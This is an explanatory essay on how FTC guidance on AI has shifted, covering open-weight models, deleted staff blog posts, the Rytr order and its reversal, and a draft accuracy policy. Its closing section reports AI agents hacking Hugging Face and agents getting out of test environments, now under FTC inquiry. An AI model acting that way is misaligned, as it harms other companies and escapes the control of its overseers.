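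The Commerce Department's NTIA took a middle position. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), published on 30 July after 332 public comments, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. It also assessed how much risk open weights add to that already posed by closed models and other technologies. This is a better test than whether criminals use open models, because criminals also use ordinary technologies such as email.

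The AI Alliance, an industry group, was pleased with both documents and called the staff's post the "FTC's recent statement". That description overstates the post's authority, because the commissioners had not adopted it.

An official in a different administration has since supported the competition argument. Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said in September 2025 that a truly open model removes a significant barrier for start-ups, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). An industry letter on Microsoft's website (2026) also supports open weights as a way to encourage competition. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models. Its spokesperson said in 2023 that offering developers a choice of models would help make it the go-to cloud platform.

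### Present harms and human extinction

The FTC published *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* on 3 January 2025, near the end of Khan's time as chair. The Office of Technology wrote it with the Division of Advertising Practices, and Atleson contributed. Staff recommended four groups of precautions that companies should take against the harm AI can cause consumers, drawn mostly from the agency's own cases. The post is one of three described here that the FTC later took off its website. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* covered the removals.

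FTC staff began with preventing harm both before and after a product goes into use, citing Rite Aid's facial recognition system as an example. The FTC alleged that the system wrongly flagged people, particularly women and people of colour, and that Rite Aid took no reasonable steps to test or ask about the system's accuracy before deploying it. It also alleged that, after deployment, the company had no procedure for tracking how often the system was wrong or what employees did in response.

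The missing records matter as much as the missing test. Suppose a chain's cameras scan a million visits a month and wrongly match one in a thousand. Even this low error rate would produce 1,000 false alerts a month, each of which could lead a guard to confront an innocent customer. The chain would discover this only by logging every alert and checking how it turned out. If it broke the results down by store and customer group, it could also see who was most affected.

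Staff also said companies should try to detect and stop impersonation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. They had fewer AI cases to draw on here. They cited a new rule against impersonating businesses and governments, a contest for ideas to stop the misuse of voice cloning, and an older case against MyEx.com, a revenge porn site. The law against these harms is well established, but it is less clear how much a company offering a general-purpose AI tool must do to prevent them.

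Far more cases support the advice against deceptive claims. Besides Operation AI Comply, staff listed actions over an AI security scanner, facial recognition software and a tool for making websites accessible. They also cited MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that the FTC challenged in 2015 for claiming to detect melanoma.

Finally, staff called for privacy and security by default. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept Alexa voice recordings, including children's, indefinitely unless users changed the settings. It also alleged that Amazon misled people about their ability to delete recordings and improved Alexa's algorithm with data it had kept unlawfully. A company can avoid the same problems by setting a deletion date when it collects data and applying that date to any copies used for training.

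Staff opened the post by calling speculation about human extinction "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns" and said they would look at AI through the agency's consumer protection and competition work. In 2023 a group of AI executives and researchers had warned in a short statement that AI could cause extinction. Venzke (2024), in *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, recalls the objection that such warnings distract from more pressing harms.

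The choice makes sense for the FTC, which has to prove its cases with evidence about particular companies and consumers. But staff gave no argument that extinction is unlikely, so the post doesn't support that claim. The agency's habit of learning from past cases also doesn't suit a disaster that happens only once. The NTIA saw a similar problem with open-weight models, where the evidence that would justify restricting a dangerous model might arrive only after someone had developed or released it.

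## Finding out whether a post still reflects the FTC's position

The quickest way to check an old FTC post is to see whether it is still on the agency's website, but that alone is a poor guide to what the agency thinks. The next steps are to find out what happened to the legal theory behind the post and to look for anything the commissioners have said since.

### Look for the page

In March 2025, two months after Ferguson became chairman, the FTC deleted more than 300 posts, most of them from Khan's time as chair, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The deleted posts included business guidance on AI. Three more AI posts disappeared later that year: "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" and "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" in August, and "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" in September.

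Common Dreams reported that the FTC gave no explanation. When Gizmodo asked for comment, it got an automatic reply from a spokesperson who was away because of the government shutdown.

Disagreement by the new leadership poorly explains why the open-weights post is missing, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged companies to release open models. A reader who inferred from the missing page that the administration opposed open weights would have been wrong.

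FTC leaders under President Biden had instead put warning labels on some of the documents they disagreed with from earlier administrations. Labels are more useful to readers than removals because they show both what the agency once said and that its leaders no longer stand behind it. Common Dreams, citing Wired's reporting, quotes an unnamed FTC source as saying the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve their records, so whether the removals broke it depends largely on whether the FTC kept copies.

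The FTC may have restored some Business Blog posts from Khan's time. In July 2026 its topic page on technology listed two from 2024, one about the messaging app NGL and one about the rule against impersonating businesses and governments. If the March 2025 removals covered all the guidance of the previous four years, as Wired reported, the FTC must have restored these two posts or left dead links to them. The page listed none of Atleson's AI posts, but it may never have included them. The only reliable way to check whether a post is still available is to open its link.

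The Technology Blog is still online, but as of 2 December 2026 the FTC's own list showed no new posts since January 2025. The list had 45 posts, and the newest was a farewell in which the writer thanks colleagues at the FTC.

A post's presence on the blog is weak evidence that the current commissioners agree with it, because nobody is adding to the blog and old posts may remain through neglect. For example, the list still includes the January 2025 post announcing staff research on surveillance pricing (setting prices for individuals using their personal data), although Ferguson had dissented over that research.

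The usual place to look for a missing post is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's free collection of dated copies of web pages. A reader can enter the post's old address and choose the last copy made before the removal. An archived copy is good evidence of what staff wrote, when they wrote it, and which statutes and cases they relied on, but it can't show the agency's current position. A lawyer could use one to show what the agency was telling companies when a client launched a product in May 2023.

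### Follow the theory into the cases

The March 2023 Business Blog post "Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones" is a good test of the second step. FTC staff listed ways fraudsters could use generative AI, including writing fake consumer reviews and running voice-cloning scams, and warned the companies that make such tools. A lawyer wrote on JD Supra that the agency could have a case against a toolmaker whose customers used its product to deceive, even if the company never intended it. The lawyer added that writing this in a blog post was very different from suing someone over it.

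The FTC acted on the idea eighteen months later, in its case against Rytr. It alleged that Rytr's writing tool could turn a little input into a detailed review, with specifics that had "no relation to the user's input", according to the law firm Proskauer. For example, a user might type "good kettle" and get a review saying that it boils in ninety seconds and has survived two house moves. If neither is true, anyone who posts the text unedited is publishing a false review. The FTC argued that the feature had little or no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. It also alleged that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

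The FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive and that offering the service was unfair. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the commissioners finalized an order banning it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since somebody will use those to produce false advertisements too. He also feared that such cases would strangle a promising technology "in its cradle".

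By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the AI Action Plan had directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the Commission voted 2–0 to cancel Rytr's order. It wrote in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation of Section 5.

They recognised at least three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means to deceive:

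- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material to use on consumers.
- It supplies a product that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The commissioners thought Rytr fitted none of these. It had not written deceptive marketing material itself, and an honest customer could use its tool to write a first draft and correct it. The FTC had never alleged that anyone published one of the reviews, let alone that Rytr knew of it. They also rejected the unfairness charge, because the FTC had not shown that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury or that any injury would outweigh the tool's benefits.

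The pencil comparison is the weakest part of the argument for Rytr. A pencil doesn't make up product details such as boiling times, and Rytr had offered a feature specifically for reviews. The heavy users are also a problem for the commissioners, since few people have honest opinions about a thousand products, and Rytr could have seen the numbers in its own records. But the commissioners were right about the missing evidence. A ban is hard to defend without showing that even one fake review reached a shopper. The FTC's case would have been much stronger if it had traced a few published fakes to Rytr and shown that the company ignored them.

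Nobody had to answer that argument in 2025, because Rytr consented to the reversal and the commissioners who had approved the order were no longer voting.

Part of the March 2023 warning still stands. The FTC accepts that a toolmaker can be liable for its customers' deception, and in 2026 it used that theory against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works over the sales material they gave Cox. A voice-cloning company that kept serving a customer after learning that the customer was impersonating a bank would also be at risk under the 2025 order. But a company should no longer expect a case merely because someone could misuse its product.

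*Keep your AI claims in check* passes this test more easily. When the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, it promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, and it has continued to bring such cases.

Old dissents are also worth reading when the leadership changes. Ferguson published his objections to the Rytr case fifteen months before the Commission adopted them.

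### Look for newer statements

Recent FTC statements on AI are easier to find in press releases, orders and speeches than on the blogs. The July 2026 topic page appears to list no blog post from after January 2025. The Business Blog may have published AI posts that the page leaves out, so the blog's own index is also worth checking. Speeches by senior staff can also help. For example, Mufarrige (2026) made AI one of three topics in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, which addressed an audience interested in advertising.

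The newer document that matters most for the posts is the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft that the commissioners released on 1 July 2026. They argued that a company may break Section 5 by steering its AI's output away from what consumers reasonably expect. They reasoned that companies promise, openly or by implication, that their systems are suitable for the tasks people give them, so consumers expect accurate answers, and a company that secretly pursues an ideological goal misleads them.

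A company could avoid the problem by telling users clearly that it has other priorities. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) warns that a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Mistakes caused by real technical limits would not by themselves violate Section 5. The commissioners did not object to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

The draft also covers state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs. The commissioners singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. They wrote that deceptive steering violates Section 5 even if a company does it to comply with state law, and the FTC argued that federal law overrides Colorado's where the two conflict.

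The draft conflicts most directly with Jillson's 2021 warning that biased algorithms could violate Section 5. The commissioners now suggest that a developer could violate it by secretly training a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts.

A hiring tool might be trained on the records of an employer that underrated its female staff for years. Correcting for those unfair ratings should make the tool better at predicting who will do the job well, so the developer can heed Jillson's warning without losing accuracy. But if the developer adjusts the scores to produce equal numbers of men and women while advertising that the tool simply picks the best candidates, it would need to disclose the adjustment under the draft. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats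 any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. That would be a mistake, because correcting the unfair ratings in the first example should improve accuracy.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argued in their *Comments* (2026) that there is no neutral model to protect. They said every useful chatbot reflects human choices because developers fine-tune it partly on people's preferences between answers. The law firm ZwillGen also argued, in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), that the FTC had misunderstood how companies build AI.

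The advocacy groups argued that the First Amendment protects these choices as it protects a newspaper's editorial decisions. They also said the commissioners had taken a political side by using "equity" as an example of distortion, and that the FTC cannot override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

Keith Fentonmiller complained in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the commissioners had not identified a single deceived consumer. The contrast with Workado is fair, since that case began with a specific number in an advertisement. Fentonmiller also recalled that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner wrote in *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one is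 a conventional case about a misleading claim.

The commissioners have a strong case when a company promises neutral answers and secretly trains its model to give false ones. That is ordinary deception, which the three groups also want the FTC to police. The case is much weaker when the promise is only implied. Calling a chatbot helpful doesn't obviously promise that accuracy was its developer's only aim, so the FTC could struggle to prove deception. It would have to judge the chatbot's answers as well as its advertising, which strengthens the First Amendment objection.

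The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, asked the FTC to go further by making AI companies tell users when an answer relies on media controlled by hostile governments (*Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy*, 2026).

The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a draft, but the title doesn't include "proposed", so it is easy to mistake for a finished policy. The entry still classed it as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. For now it reflects the views of the two sitting commissioners, and a company with customers in Colorado would be unwise to treat it as permission to ignore the state's law.

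### AI agents and the inquiry of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At a Reuters event on 25 September, Ferguson said existing law should come first and accused companies of describing agents as if they were people to avoid blame. Ferguson said nobody would ask what to do about the tool "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it". Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* called this the administration's clearest message yet on who is liable for agents.

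Zweifel-Keegan contrasts these remarks with the Rytr dissent. The tone has changed, but the two positions are compatible. In both cases Ferguson would hold the person giving the instructions responsible. Rytr's customers decided what to do with their reviews, and a developer running a security test tells the agent what to do. It is harder to say who should be responsible if a customer asks an agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into the airline's computers to get one.

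Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now need detailed logs showing who authorised a task, what the agent had permission to do and what limits applied. Such logs are a good idea, but calling them a de facto federal standard reads too much into a conference remark. Ferguson's remarks fit Atleson's 2023 warning that a company cannot excuse a failure by calling its technology a black box.

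On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). It had opened the investigation that summer. The agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including those at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) expected the demands within weeks.

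An official told Reuters that Ferguson was already concerned about the companies before the Hugging Face attack, which made the matter more urgent. The inquiry reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and cases of agents getting out of their test environments. Opening an investigation does not mean the FTC has found a violation. The leading developers also agreed to voluntary safety commitments at the White House that week, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether they keep them.

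The inquiry also changes how to read the remark about human extinction in "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", which the FTC took down about a year before opening the inquiry. An agent escaping a test and attacking another company is far from human extinction, but it is much closer to the loss of control that some people fear could cause it.
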